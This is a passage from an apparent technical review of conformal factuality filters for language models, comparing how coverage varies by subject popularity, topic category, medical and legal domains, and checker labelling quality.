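For people with few properties and an IMDb entry, the single cutoff's error was 1.8 points for Llama and 2.8 points for Mistral, compared with 5.6 and 7.6 points for the regression. So a cutoff that adapts to each biography can be less even across groups than a fixed one if it adapts to the wrong features.

Several of the groups that improved most over the single cutoff consisted of people with 100 or more properties. This may be because the single cutoff overcovered famous people to compensate for undercoverage elsewhere, as in Noh and colleagues' results. However, Liu and Wu report only absolute errors for these groups, so famous people could instead have been undercovered.

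There is much less evidence of a gap by gender or nationality alone. The single cutoff was off by 1.4 points for women in Mistral's biographies, about what chance would produce for a group that makes up 15 to 20% of the sample. The group-aware method increased this error to 1.9 points. Nationality appears in several of the groups with large errors, but usually combined with a low or very high number of properties. Liu and Wu found no consistent pattern in which groups benefited most from the group-aware methods.

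*Beyond Procedure* (2026) reports coverage by gender directly, but for a different task, in which the system reads a biography and returns a set of possible labels. With a single cutoff, coverage was 90.9% for women and 88.2% for men. Calibrating men and women separately brought both groups to about 90%, but closing this gap of less than three points made the men's sets less precise. Their average size grew from 1.70 to 2.03 labels, and the share with just one label fell from 60% to 29%.

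### A calibration error 263 times as large

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the frequency of true claims, so that, for example, 75% of claims with a score of 0.75 are true. Liu and Wu measured calibration for single claims by squaring the difference between score and frequency at each of five score levels and averaging the squares.

After a standard correction called Platt scaling, which fits a curve from raw scores to probabilities, the error for Llama's biographies was 0.00022 overall and 0.05791 in the worst group, or 263 times as high. For Mistral, the ratio was 198.

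Squaring exaggerates the contrast. The square roots are 1.5 and 24 percentage points, a ratio of 16. The ratio is also large because the overall error is almost zero, as a comparison of the correction methods for Llama shows:

| Correction | Overall error, square root | Worst-group error, square root | Ratio of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57 points | 65 points | 1.3 |
| Histogram binning | 9 points | 28 points | 9 |
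| Platt scaling | 1.5 points | 24 points | 263 |
| Regression with group attributes | 1.2 points | 8 points | 42 |

Histogram binning, which corrects the scores separately at each level, has a far smaller ratio than Platt scaling but larger errors both overall and in the worst group. Uncorrected scores have the best ratio but the largest errors. The 24-point error is more useful than the ratio, and it is serious for someone who reads the score as a probability.

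It is also unlikely to be noise. Even a group of 85 people has about 2,000 claims in Llama's biographies. Claims from the same biography tend to be right or wrong together, so they are equivalent to fewer than 2,000 independent observations, but a 24-point error is still far too large to be due to chance.

For both models, the worst group was people from Europe or the Middle East with fewer than 25 Wikidata properties. Among people with few properties, Llama's error was 16 points for those with no sport listed but about 5 points for those with one, perhaps because athletes' biographies follow a more predictable pattern.

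A conformal cutoff doesn't need the scores to be probabilities, so scores that are 24 points too high or too low in the worst group don't imply that a 90% filter misses its target by 24 points there. Coverage can still be even across groups if confident false claims are about equally common in each.

### Are the labels fair to obscure people?

If the checker wrongly rejects true claims about obscure people more often than true claims about famous people, the results will show a coverage gap even where none exists. The effect can be large, because a single rejected claim makes a whole biography fail. Suppose the filter keeps ten claims about each person, all of them true. If the checker wrongly rejects 1% of claims about famous people and 3% of claims about obscure people, and each error is independent of the others, about 10% of biographies of famous people and 26% of those of obscure people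 will fail.

Cherian and colleagues' allowance of three false claims protects against a checker that occasionally rejects true claims. If the checker wrongly rejected 5% of true claims, fewer than 2% of biographies with 20 true claims would have four or more rejected. At a rate of 15%, the share would rise to 35%, so the allowance doesn't help much if the checker is badly biased.

*The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) provides evidence of such a bias, using texts about rivers, disasters and cars instead of people. The factuality scores of English texts by Llama and Qwen models rose for little-known subjects when the checker could use Wikipedia search results and linked pages as well as the subject's own page. Scores fell for well-known and moderately known subjects, since the subject's own page already provided enough context. A checker that relies on the subject's own page is therefore likely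 to underestimate a model's factuality on obscure subjects.

In Noh and colleagues' results at the 80% target, the failure rate was 11 percentage points higher for the least-viewed people than for the most-viewed. Their filter kept only about 0.8 claims per little-known person. To explain the whole gap, the checker would have had to wrongly reject more than one in ten of these claims, even if it made no such mistakes about famous people. That rate is possible but seems high, since the surviving claims are the ones with the highest confidence and probably include many basic facts that even a short article would contain.

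The regression errors in Liu and Wu's study are more vulnerable to labelling mistakes. Their checker was a small model, and they relied on Min and colleagues' finding that automated labels are a good proxy for human ones. A labelling method can be accurate on average but less accurate for obscure people, the same problem that affects the coverage guarantee.

The checker can also be too lenient. One of the filtered texts that Liu and Wu present as entirely correct includes the claim that the work of the Greek philosopher Anaximander "has survived to the present day", but only a fragment of his writing survives. If a checker accepts more false claims about obscure people, the measured gap will be too small.

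Separate cutoffs don't solve this problem, because they are set using the same labels. If the labels too often mark true claims about obscure people as false, a group-aware filter will delete true claims about them to reach a target it had already met. A better test would have people check a sample of claims from each popularity band, using sources beyond Wikipedia, and compare their verdicts with the automated labels.

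### Different kinds of obscurity

Page views and Wikidata properties measure different things. *Think Before You Link* (2026), a paper on matching names in a text to Wikipedia articles, distinguishes subjects that few people look up from those with few links, statements or language editions in Wikidata. A person who suddenly becomes famous, for instance, may have many page views but little information in Wikidata until volunteers add it. The lowest bands in Cherian and colleagues' and Liu and Wu's studies may therefore contain quite different people.

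Obscurity also affects some kinds of error more than others. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates errors that draw on what a model has learned about a subject from errors that have little connection to the subject. For the least-viewed subjects, 94% of LLaMA-3-8B's answers were unconnected errors. For the most-viewed, 52% of answers were correct, 34% were unconnected errors, and 14% were errors that drew on knowledge of the subject. The model's internal states for this last kind of error often resemble those for correct answers.

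A filter won't necessarily do worst on obscure people, since a larger share of the errors about famous people may be confident ones. Noh and colleagues' results suggest that, for GPT-3.5-Turbo's biographies and a single cutoff, the greater number of errors about obscure people outweighed this. The result could be different with another model or score.

Research on newer models has measured accuracy by popularity rather than conformal coverage. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* found that factuality was strongly correlated with popularity and that GPT-5 scored highest at every popularity level. *Beyond Questions* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Scout on 600 subjects in three popularity bands and found that the effect of popularity depended on the model. In every band, between 51% and 54% of the facts Llama 4 Scout gave were correct, though it gave only a small part of what there was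 to know.

*Beyond Questions* also shows that the subjects usually sampled are far less obscure than typical ones. In its random sample of Wikidata subjects, which isn't limited to people, 62% had fewer than 20 statements. The people in Liu and Wu's study all come from Google queries or the Wikipedia articles that accompany them, and those in Cherian and colleagues' study all have a Wikipedia page. Neither study can include someone without a page, such as a local councillor or a private individual, because a FActScore-style checker would have nothing to check the biography against.

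## Eight kinds of subject, from inventions to artworks

A general assistant gets questions about cities, films and historical events as well as people, and its developer may calibrate one filter on all of them together. Mohri and Hashimoto warned that a single domain could then miss the target. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, by Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, tests Mohri and Hashimoto's filter in this situation.

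The experiment covers eight categories: biographies, cities, movies, inventions, books, artworks, landmarks and events. Three small open models, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, each wrote 300 texts per category. GPT-4o labelled the claims, and a filtered text counts as a success only if every remaining claim is true.

The confidence score, called Claim Conditioned Probability, is calculated from the probabilities the model gave to the words of a claim. It is meant to measure only uncertainty about the claim's content, not its phrasing. Rubashevskii and colleagues chose it because it was the best of six scores at picking out false claims for all three models.

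They set an 80% target and split the texts at random 100 times. In each split, they used 1,680 texts (70%) to calculate the single cutoff and tested it on the other 720, about 90 per category. Each category makes up 12.5% of the prompts, less than the permitted error rate of 20%, so by the α/p limit the average guarantees no minimum coverage for any one category.

### Coverage by category

The paper has two versions with slightly different results. This table gives coverage with the single cutoff in the earlier version:

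| Category | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventions | 84.6% | 85.7% | 85.1% |
| Books | 82.0% | 78.1% | 85.7% |
| Movies | 81.8% | 80.1% | 87.7% |
| Biographies | 81.4% | 78.6% | 73.9% |
| Cities | 78.3% | 83.0% | 86.4% |
| Events | 77.4% | 77.9% | 73.4% |
| Artworks | 77.4% | 79.9% | 68.0% |
| Landmarks | 73.5% | 76.7% | 80.4% |

The revised version changed the most extreme figures by at most three points. Its figures for Mistral include 73.3% for Landmarks, 75.5% for Artworks and 85.6% for Inventions. Those for Gemma include 65.1% for Artworks, 74.0% for Events, 75.4% for Biographies and 87.7% for Movies.

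The columns average 79.5%, 80.0% and 80.1%, so the filter meets its guarantee over the whole mix. But a developer who calibrated Gemma on this mix and then used it for a museum guide, with questions only about artworks, events and people, would get about 72%.

### Which gaps exceed noise

The paper reports a standard deviation across splits next to each figure, typically 3 to 4 points. Drawing 90 texts at random from a pool of 300 would by itself produce a spread of about 3.5 points, so most of the variation is due to chance in which texts were drawn.

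Averaging over 100 splits removes that luck, but with only 300 distinct texts per category, the standard error is still √(0.8 × 0.2 / 300), or 2.3 points. Even if the eight categories did not really differ, we would expect the lowest coverage to be a little over 3 points below the target.

Llama's lowest coverage, 76.7% for Landmarks, is close to the target. Its coverage clearly differs from the target only for Inventions, where it is higher. Someone who tested only Llama would have little reason to think the single cutoff undercovers any category.

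Mistral's shortfall in Landmarks is 6.5 points, or 2.8 standard errors. The chance that at least one of eight categories would fall that far short by luck is about one in fifty. Mistral's shortfall in Artworks is less certain. It was 2.6 points in the earlier version and 4.5 in the revised one, which is still just under two standard errors.

Seven of Gemma's eight categories were more than 5 points from the target, too many to attribute to chance, which would put fewer than one that far away on average. The shortfall for Artworks was 12 points in the earlier version and 15 in the revised one.

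Undercoverage persists under a stricter target. In the revised version's test with a 95% target, coverage for Landmarks was 90.6%, so the failure rate was nearly twice the permitted 5%.

### Why the failing category changes

The obvious guess is that the filter fails on the subjects the model knows least about. For Mistral, this is wrong. Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, designed the eight categories and ran the same version of Mistral on 100 items from each. Their results show how often its claims were false before any filtering, and how well the same confidence score found the false ones:

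| Category | False claims | Score compared with random ranking | Coverage in the later experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventions | 16% | 2.3 times | 84.6% |
| Books | 10% | 1.5 times | 82.0% |
| Movies | 10% | 2.7 times | 81.8% |
| Biographies | 27% | 1.7 times | 81.4% |
| Cities | 20% | 1.8 times | 78.3% |
| Events | 11% | 1.5 times | 77.4% |
| Artworks | 24% | 1.4 times | 77.4% |
| Landmarks | 12% | 1.7 times | 73.5% |

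The third column shows the score's PR-AUC divided by that of a random ranking. PR-AUC equals 1 if the score ranks every false claim as less certain than every true one. The division is needed because a random ranking's PR-AUC is close to the share of false claims.

Mistral's error rate per claim was more than twice as high for people as for landmarks, yet biographies met the target and landmarks missed it. These real data show the same pattern as the invented example of tax law and local history. The quality of the score explains the differences in coverage somewhat better than the error rate does. The score worked best for movies and inventions, which were overcovered, and worst for artworks and events, which fell short. But books and cities don't fit this explanation, and the score's performance on landmarks was in the middle.

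The fit is loose partly because PR-AUC averages over the whole ranking, while the filter keeps only about the most confident sixth of Mistral's claims. A score can identify doubtful claims well overall and still give a few false ones enough confidence to pass the filter.

The number of claims that survive is more revealing. A single cutoff keeps more claims in categories where the model tends to be confident, and each extra claim is another chance for the text to fail. For each model, take the four categories that lost the smallest share of their claims and compare them with the other four:

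| Model | Average coverage, four least-filtered categories | Average coverage, four most-filtered categories |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 77.6% | 81.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.2% | 81.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.9% | 86.2% |

For Gemma, the four categories that lost the fewest claims (Events, Biographies, Landmarks and Artworks) also had the four lowest coverages. So the categories that fail tend to be those where the model is overconfident, and these vary by model. For instance, Llama kept 22% of its claims about movies, while Gemma kept only 15%.

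A developer therefore can't assume that one model's weak categories will also be weak in another. Replacing Mistral with Gemma, with the same prompts and target, would have fixed the undercoverage of Landmarks but caused it for Biographies. Inventions are the exception, since all three models overcovered them by about 5 points.

### The newer model is less even

Gemma 3, the largest of the three models, came out in 2025, about a year after the other two. In the revised version, it missed the target by an average of 6.45 points, compared with 3.60 for Mistral. In the earlier version, the averages were 6.3 for Gemma, 2.9 for Mistral and 2.2 for Llama. Chance alone would produce an average of a little under 2 points.

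About 14% of Gemma's claims were false, compared with 17% for Llama and 19% for Mistral. But its errors are harder to detect. Its confidence score was only 1.7 times as good as a random ranking, compared with 1.9 times for Mistral and 2.2 times for Llama. When the score separates true claims from false ones less well, the cutoff depends more on how confident the model sounds about a given kind of subject.

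That order matches the order of the average gaps. The explanation is plausible, but three models can't establish it, especially as they come from three developers and differ in much more than size and age. The results do rule out the assumption that a more accurate model will automatically have more even coverage. The conformal recipe adjusts the overall cutoff to the model's accuracy, so any improvement shared by all categories loosens the cutoff and leaves the differences between categories in place.

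### Cutoffs that differ by category

Rubashevskii and colleagues compared the single cutoff with per-group calibration, which brought every category to about 80%. That result was almost guaranteed, because the random splits make the texts exchangeable within each category. It confirms that the gaps come from sharing a cutoff, but it doesn't show that per-category cutoffs would work as well on next year's questions.

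Their own method doesn't need category labels. It turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and works as follows:

1. Train a small neural network on 30% of the texts to predict, from the embedding, the cutoff that a prompt needs.
2. Divide the claim scores for each prompt by its predicted cutoff.
3. Calculate one ordinary conformal cutoff for these ratios from another 40% of the texts.

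If the predictions are good, the ratios are distributed similarly for all kinds of prompt, so one cutoff suits them all. Even if the predictions are bad, the 80% guarantee still holds on average, because step 3 uses texts the network has not seen.

The method achieved most of the improvement that per-group calibration does. In the earlier version, it reduced the average distance from target coverage to 1.1 percentage points for Mistral, 1.4 for Llama and 1.5 for Gemma. Gemma's coverage for Artworks rose from 68% to 77% but remained the lowest of its eight categories.

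The prompts made this fairly easy. Shelmanov and colleagues used a fixed wording for each category, such as "Tell me about the landmark" followed by a name. If the later experiment kept these templates, nearly every prompt includes the name of its category. A plot of the embeddings does show well-separated clusters. Real users mix subjects and rarely label them, so a network would have more trouble predicting the right cutoff for their questions.

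Predicted cutoffs are also less stable. The share of Mistral's claims that the filter deleted in a category varied from split to split by about 1 percentage point with the single cutoff and by 2 to 5 points with predicted cutoffs. This larger variation matters to a developer who trains the network only once.

### The price of an 80% target

All the methods delete roughly 80% to 90% of the claims. In the revised version, moving away from the single cutoff barely changed the total but shifted deletions between categories. The earlier version shows the shift in detail for Gemma:

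| Category | Deleted, single cutoff | Deleted, predicted cutoff | Change in coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventions | 88.2% | 81.5% | −4.8 points |
| Cities | 86.5% | 80.8% | −9.1 points |
| Movies | 85.0% | 80.4% | −8.2 points |
| Books | 83.8% | 80.7% | −3.5 points |
| Artworks | 81.0% | 81.0% | +8.9 points |
| Landmarks | 80.7% | 80.5% | −0.5 points |
| Biographies | 79.5% | 81.8% | +5.9 points |
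| Events | 79.4% | 79.4% | +9.2 points |

The four overcovered categories at the top had less text deleted than before. Of the undercovered categories, only Biographies lost noticeably more. Coverage for Events and Artworks rose by about 9 points with no additional deletions, which a uniformly stricter cutoff for each category could not achieve. The network must also have varied the cutoff from prompt to prompt within each category, deleting more where errors were likely and less elsewhere.

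So evening out coverage removed few extra claims here. Most of the loss came from the guarantee itself. Mistral's texts in Shelmanov and colleagues' test set averaged about 24 claims. If the later texts were of similar length, the single cutoff left fewer than four claims in an average text and between two and three in a text about an artwork.

Most of what the filter removed was true. Only about 19% of Mistral's claims were false, yet the filter deleted 84% of all its claims. Even if the filter caught every false claim, more than three quarters of the deleted claims must have been true. For Gemma, the same calculation gives more than four fifths. Noh and colleagues make the same complaint about existing conformal filters.

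Users in an undercovered category see more errors without getting much more text. Gemma's single cutoff kept 19% of the claims about artworks and 15% of those about movies, but the failure rate was 32% for artworks and 12% for movies.

### GPT-4o as the judge

Rubashevskii and colleagues report that GPT-4o's labels had an F1 score of 0.898 when people checked 40 of them. F1, which is 1 for a perfect labeller, combines precision (the share of flagged claims that deserve the flag) with recall (the share of claims deserving the flag that the labeller finds).

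Forty claims is a very small sample. If 0.898 were simply the share of correct labels, the margin of error would be about 9 points either way. Spread evenly across the eight categories, 40 claims come to five each, too few to tell whether GPT-4o labels landmarks less accurately than books.

Shelmanov and colleagues had earlier compared GPT-4o's labels with manual ones for another version of Mistral, and the two agreed on 97% of 97 English claims. Their procedure prompts GPT-4o to reason about a claim and then label it supported, unsupported or unknown. They describe no search step, so the label apparently rests on GPT-4o's training, whereas the biography studies checked claims against Wikipedia.

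As with the biographies, uneven labelling could explain some of the gaps. A text about a landmark keeps about four claims under Mistral's single cutoff. If GPT-4o wrongly rejected an additional 2% of true claims about landmarks, but no extra claims in other categories, coverage for landmarks would drop from 80% to about 74%, which is as large as Mistral's measured shortfall.

Gemma's results are harder to explain this way. GPT-4o judged all three models' texts about artworks, and Llama's coverage there was 79.9%. If GPT-4o were simply bad at judging claims about artworks, Llama's coverage should have been lower too. GPT-4o could still mislabel Gemma's claims in particular, for example if Gemma mentions more details that GPT-4o fails to recognise as true. Conversely, if Gemma and GPT-4o both get the same fact about a painting wrong, the measured coverage is too high.

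Human checks of a few hundred claims that survived the filter, from Artworks, Landmarks and Movies, would settle much of this.

### Famous subjects, not rare ones

None of the eight categories is a rare topic. Shelmanov and colleagues got their subjects by asking GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus for the 100 most famous cities, landmarks, artworks and so on. Their prompt for cities starts the list with Paris, Amsterdam and Osaka. They chose relatively famous subjects so that the models would know a lot about them but still make many errors.

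Rubashevskii and colleagues tripled the number of items per category, which presumably added some less famous ones. But the 300th most famous landmark is still better known than nearly every building someone might ask about. The categories divide items by kind of subject, so each one mixes the more and less famous items on its list.

The eight categories don't form a clear scale of difficulty either. The earlier version of the paper describes Inventions as more complex and Biographies as easier, but Mistral's claims about people were false much more often than its claims about inventions. Even if Inventions is more complex in some other sense, the single cutoff overcovered that category.

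The experiment therefore shows that a filter can fall well short of its target on an ordinary, popular kind of subject. Gemma's shortfall for famous artworks was at least twice the 6 points that Noh and colleagues found for the least-viewed people at the same target, although the models, scores and labels differed. A test of what obscurity adds would need to sort the artworks by page views, calibrate on the same mix, and include enough little-known paintings to measure them separately.

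## Medical and legal questions

A filter that falls a few points short of its target does little harm on questions about famous landmarks but could hurt someone on questions about medicines. The medical evidence comes mostly from exam questions and machine-labelled answers. Several studies that look relevant can't show a gap between subjects because they calibrate each subject separately.

### Sixteen exam subjects

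Kumar and colleagues gave each of their 16 exam subjects its own cutoff, and every subject met the 90% target, but the medical subjects required large answer sets to meet it. On average, LLaMA-13B's sets included 3.2 of the four options for clinical knowledge, 3.3 for anatomy, and 3.4 for both college medicine and professional medicine.

Later work often repeats this design. *Correctness Coverage Evaluation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2025) found coverage on target for two collections of medical exam questions and four MMLU subjects, but it calibrated and tested on separate parts of each dataset. *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (2025) did the same for eight subjects, including Clinical Knowledge and College Medicine. Because each dataset or subject had its own cutoff, neither study could detect a coverage gap caused by sharing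 one cutoff across them.

Kumar and colleagues also applied cutoffs from one subject to another. A cutoff from high school computer science gave only about 83% coverage on business ethics. Business ethics needed longer sets than computer science when each had its own cutoff (3.4 options against 3.2), so the borrowed cutoff was too tight. Coverage was closer to the target when the subjects were related, such as clinical knowledge, anatomy and high school biology.

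The 83% figure comes from one hand-picked pair out of 240 possible pairs. With 100 questions in each subject, the minimum allowed, sampling error would be about 3 points in the cutoff and another 3 in the test, or a little over 4 combined. The 7-point shortfall is therefore weak evidence by itself.

Rubashevskii and colleagues calibrated 16 MMLU subjects jointly, as the developer of a general assistant probably would. With Llama-2-7B, coverage over all the subjects was on target, but it was below target for Clinical Knowledge and above target for Professional Medicine. They describe the deviations as substantial and plot them as curves, without giving numbers.

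If these results hold up, "medicine" is too coarse a group. A developer who pooled these two subjects might see coverage close to the target. A separate cutoff for medicine wouldn't help much, because it would be close to the shared one and both deviations would remain.

Clinical Knowledge was the one subject to fall short, which is also odd because Professional Medicine was slightly harder, judging by the set sizes for LLaMA-13B. One possible explanation is that when a model can't distinguish the options, it spreads its probability evenly, giving each of the four about 25% and a score of about 0.75. If the shared cutoff is 0.85, the set then includes all four options and can't miss the correct one. On an easier subject, the model may put 90% on a wrong option, leaving at most 10% for the correct one. The correct option's score is then at least 0.90, so the set excludes it. This explanation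 is only a guess for Llama-2-7B, but it could be tested with set sizes by subject.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) tests three 70-billion-parameter models on clinical questions, using a single cutoff per model and a 90% coverage target. It reports coverage by medical specialty and question type. Each prediction set includes only options that the model chose in repeated samples, so coverage in a specialty can't exceed the share of questions with at least one correct sample.

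### Moving a cutoff between disciplines

In *SConU*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a test similar to Kumar and colleagues', but used MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. When the calibration questions came from one discipline and the test questions from another, LLaMA-3.1-8B's error rate significantly exceeded the limit for some pairs of disciplines.

That limit was already loose, at 28%. For each discipline, Wang and colleagues calculated the share of questions for which the model's samples included no correct answer, which is the lowest error rate any cutoff could reach. They set the limit to the highest of these shares. So in at least one discipline, no cutoff could meet an 80% guarantee.

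They also report that, in tests of eight models on Health and Economics, the average error rate sometimes exceeded the limit even though the calibration and test questions came from the same discipline. They attribute this to outliers that violate exchangeability, but a random split of a single pool is exchangeable even if the pool contains outliers.

A more likely cause is a practice that Wang and colleagues criticise. Earlier methods discard calibration questions for which no sampled answer is correct, which makes the calibration set easier than the test set. A medical developer who did this would get a cutoff that excludes too many answers from the prediction set, and the guarantee would fail even on average.

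### When the set rules something out

*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) shows how much average coverage can depend on sets that contain every answer option and so always include the correct one. It tested two models, Qwen and Jais, on medical exam questions, and overall coverage was close to the 90% target.

For Qwen in English, 25% of sets contained every option and therefore included the correct answer. If overall coverage is exactly 90%, the other 75% of sets must account for the remaining 65 points, so their coverage is 65/75, or 87%.

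| Model and language | Sets with every option | Implied coverage of all other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 25% | 87% |
| Qwen, Arabic | 40% | 83% |
| Jais, English | 55% | 78% |
| Jais, Arabic | 67% | 70% |

The paper also reports accuracy for Qwen's one-option sets, which a clinician would naturally take to be the most reliable. With rescaled probabilities, these sets were correct 87% of the time in English and 78% in Arabic. With raw probabilities, the figures were 84% and 71%.

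Kumar and colleagues had found fairly even coverage across set sizes for most subjects, including sets with one option, so the pattern isn't universal. Set size also depends on the model's own confidence, so grouping by it has the same circularity as grouping by a verifier's scores. Still, users can see the size of the set, so the shortfall matters in practice. The questions differed between the two languages, so the figures can't isolate the effect of language.

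### Patients' questions

Patients rarely ask multiple-choice questions. MedLFQA, a benchmark that *OLAPH* (2024) assembled from existing datasets, asks for longer answers. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes its sources as follows:

| Source | Questions | Content |
|---|---|---|
| HealthSearchQA | 3,047 | Consumer health questions |
| K-QA | 1,077 | Questions that need medical knowledge |
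| MedicationQA | 627 | Medicines and their interactions |
| LiveQA | 100 | Real consumer questions from the US National Library of Medicine |

Cherian and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo answer the questions and GPT-4o split the answers into claims. GPT-3.5-Turbo then labelled a claim true if the benchmark's reference answer supported it. Physicians or other experts wrote some of the reference answers, including those for 201 K-QA questions, and language models wrote others. As with the Wikipedia checks, a correct claim counts as false if the reference answer doesn't mention it.

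This experiment doesn't measure the single cutoff's coverage for each source. Cherian and colleagues report how many claims their methods keep in each source and whether the methods' stated probabilities match the share of correct answers. The methods in their detailed comparison fit the cutoff to the source, among other features, so coverage should be close to the target in each source by design. The researchers warn that filtered answers are less reliable on subjects that are probably rare in the training data, but their evidence comes from the biographies.

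Their filtering removed most claims, which is why someone might want a weaker guarantee. At a 90% target, it kept 24% of claims on average with the sampling score and 39% with a learned combination of four scores.

The version of their method that lets the promised probability vary sets it in four steps:

1. Filter each answer in a held-out sample at 50 different error rates, and record the lowest rate from which at least 70% of the claims survive.
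2. Fit a regression that predicts this error rate from the source, the lengths of the question and answer, and the confidence scores.
3. Restrict the prediction to between 10% and 50%, so that the stated probability of a fully correct answer is between 50% and 90%.
4. Calibrate the cutoff on fresh data, so that the stated probabilities match the actual ones on average.

One of the questions was how often a shingles vaccine is required. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered that the vaccine is for adults aged 50 and over, that it takes two doses two to six months apart, that people should get it once in their lifetime, and that it is best to ask a healthcare provider. The filter deleted nearly all of this answer when it used a single cutoff and a 90% guarantee, while the adaptive method kept nearly all of it with a 63% guarantee.

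The 63% version also used the better combination of scores, so the lower guarantee doesn't explain all of the improvement. A 63% guarantee is also low for medical advice, since more than a third of answers with that label would contain at least one claim that the reference answer doesn't support. Noh and colleagues argue that lowering the guarantee makes the filter hard to use where errors have serious consequences. But the 90% version isn't obviously better, because it gives the patient almost no information.

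### Grouping the same answers in two ways

Noh and colleagues did measure the single cutoff's coverage on MedLFQA. They drew 2,000 of these answers and split them as they had the biographies. They grouped the questions by what the user wants: information ("what is"), an interpretation of symptoms ("should I worry") or advice on what to do ("can I take"). They also grouped the answers by the same text-based risk index as before. At an 80% target, coverage was:

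| Group | Single cutoff | Fitted cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 81% | 76% |
| Interpretation | 80% | 84% |
| Advice on action | 79% | 85% |
| Low risk index | 84% | 83% |
| Medium risk index | 83% | 81% |
| High risk index | 73% | 78% |

With the single cutoff, coverage did not differ by type of question, but for answers with a high risk index it was 7 points below the target. If each risk band has a third of the answers, the standard error is about 1.5 points, so this shortfall is too large to be chance. The shortfalls of 2 points at a 90% target and 1 point at 95% could be noise.

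The biographies showed the opposite pattern, with a gap by page views but none by risk index. This may be because the features that raise the index, such as the word "cure", are better warning signs in medical advice than in biographies. A grouping that shows the problem on one task can fail to show it on another.

The fitted cutoff narrowed the coverage gap for high-risk answers but left requests for information below target, with 76% coverage at the 80% target and 86% at the 90% target. The single cutoff had met both targets for these requests. Liu and Wu's regression had a similar side effect on biographies of people with few Wikidata properties.

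The single cutoff had even coverage across question types, but at the 80% target it kept only 6% of claims, or about one per answer, while the fitted cutoff kept 56%. A developer who switched to the fitted cutoff to get usable answers would undercover one of the most ordinary kinds of medical question. Noh and colleagues' own method had 79% or 80% coverage in all six groups and kept 71% of claims.

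### Drug labels and radiology reports

In *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, Shrestha and Kim (2026) had GPT-4.1 extract items such as drug names, conditions and side effects from 1,000 US drug labels. They tried to limit the share of accepted items that are wrong. This is the error rate that a user of those items would see, but it is different from coverage.

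Only 2.3% of the 110,664 items were wrong, so a single cutoff with a 5% error limit accepted all of them. But in the label's section on use in children, 25.7% of items were wrong. That section supplied about a fifth of the errors but less than 2% of the items, so every item in it could be wrong without breaking the overall limit.

Shrestha and Kim then set a separate cutoff for each section, again with a 5% limit:

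| Section of the label | Items | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse reactions | 63,442 | 0% |
| Indications and usage | 34,895 | 0% |
| Drug interactions | 7,251 | 59.8% |
| Contraindications | 2,109 | 41.5% |
| Pediatric use | 1,954 | 100% |
| Pregnancy | 545 | 0.4% |
| Geriatric use | 468 | 0% |

No cutoff brought the error rate for pediatric use below 5%, so a person would have to review the entire section. For drug interactions, meeting the 5% limit required sending well over half of the items to review.

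GPT-5-mini judged whether the label supported each item, and it may be stricter on some sections than others. The data were split into calibration and test sets by item, so items from the same label could appear in both sets, and error rates on new labels may be higher.

The radiology test compared items extracted from 100 chest X-ray reports with physicians' annotations, and set a limit of 10% on the share of accepted items that were wrong. With a single cutoff, the error rate exceeded that limit even on average, at 12.4% for GPT-4.1 and 13.0% for Llama-4-Maverick. Such misses can be expected, because the rule picks a cutoff whose error rate on the calibration data is within the limit but adds no margin for sampling error.

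The hardest items were uncertain findings, which reports express with phrases such as "cannot exclude". Of the uncertain findings that GPT-4.1 extracted, 69% were wrong, as were 56% of those that Llama-4-Maverick extracted. No cutoff could meet the 10% error limit for either model. The physicians' annotations contained only 88 such findings, but the error rates are too far above the limit for the small sample to change that conclusion.

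A confidence cutoff set on drug labels would probably do badly on radiology reports. Nearly all radiology items would pass the 38% cutoff, though 15% to 20% of them were wrong. Part of the difference between drug labels and radiology reports may come from stricter marking, since a radiology item had to match the physicians' annotation exactly in wording and category.

### Legal questions

No published study appears to measure conformal coverage for legal questions as a group. Kumar et al., Cherian et al. and Noh et al. mention law or legal work when explaining why reliable answers matter, but none reports a result for it.

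The nearest evidence is Noh and colleagues' test on ExpertQA, a dataset by Malaviya and colleagues (2024). For this dataset, 484 experts in 32 fields wrote questions from their professional lives and checked the claims in language models' answers. That makes its labels more trustworthy than those of MedLFQA or the biographies. Noh and colleagues sorted the questions into biology and medicine, technology and science, and "Common", which contains all other fields. Any legal questions are in that last group. With a single cutoff, coverage was:

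| Target | Biology and medicine | Technology and science | Common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| 90% | 92% | 90% | 89% |
| 95% | 92% | 91% | 89% |

The common group had the lowest coverage at every target, but only by 1 to 3 points, which could be noise. More surprisingly, coverage hardly changed with the target. At the 95% target, all three groups fell short, with average coverage of 91%.

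Tied confidence scores are the likely cause. If about 9% of answers contain a false claim with the highest possible score, a filter that keeps claims exactly at the cutoff can't remove those claims, however strict the target. A correct implementation would delete everything in that case. A law firm that bought such a filter with a 95% guarantee would get less than 95% even on average across all areas of law.

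Common combines law with every other field outside science and medicine, so we can infer very little about law from its results. Two neighbouring medical subjects deviated from the target in opposite directions, and a group this broad could easily hide a shortfall or an excess in law. A direct test would calibrate on a general mix of questions, report coverage by area of law and jurisdiction, and have lawyers check the claims that remain after filtering.

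## Translation and low-resource languages

A developer whose users write in fifty languages can calibrate a cutoff on pooled prompts from all of them, on English prompts alone, or on each language separately. Only the pooled cutoff tests the average guarantee under its own assumptions, because the test prompts come from the same mix as the calibration prompts. Coverage can still fall short in one language while the guarantee holds. If the cutoff comes from English, the guarantee does not extend to Urdu, because Urdu prompts are not exchangeable with English ones. If each language has its own cutoff, coverage should be on target in every language by design, so the size of the answer sets is the more informative measure.

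### Sixteen language pairs, one cutoff

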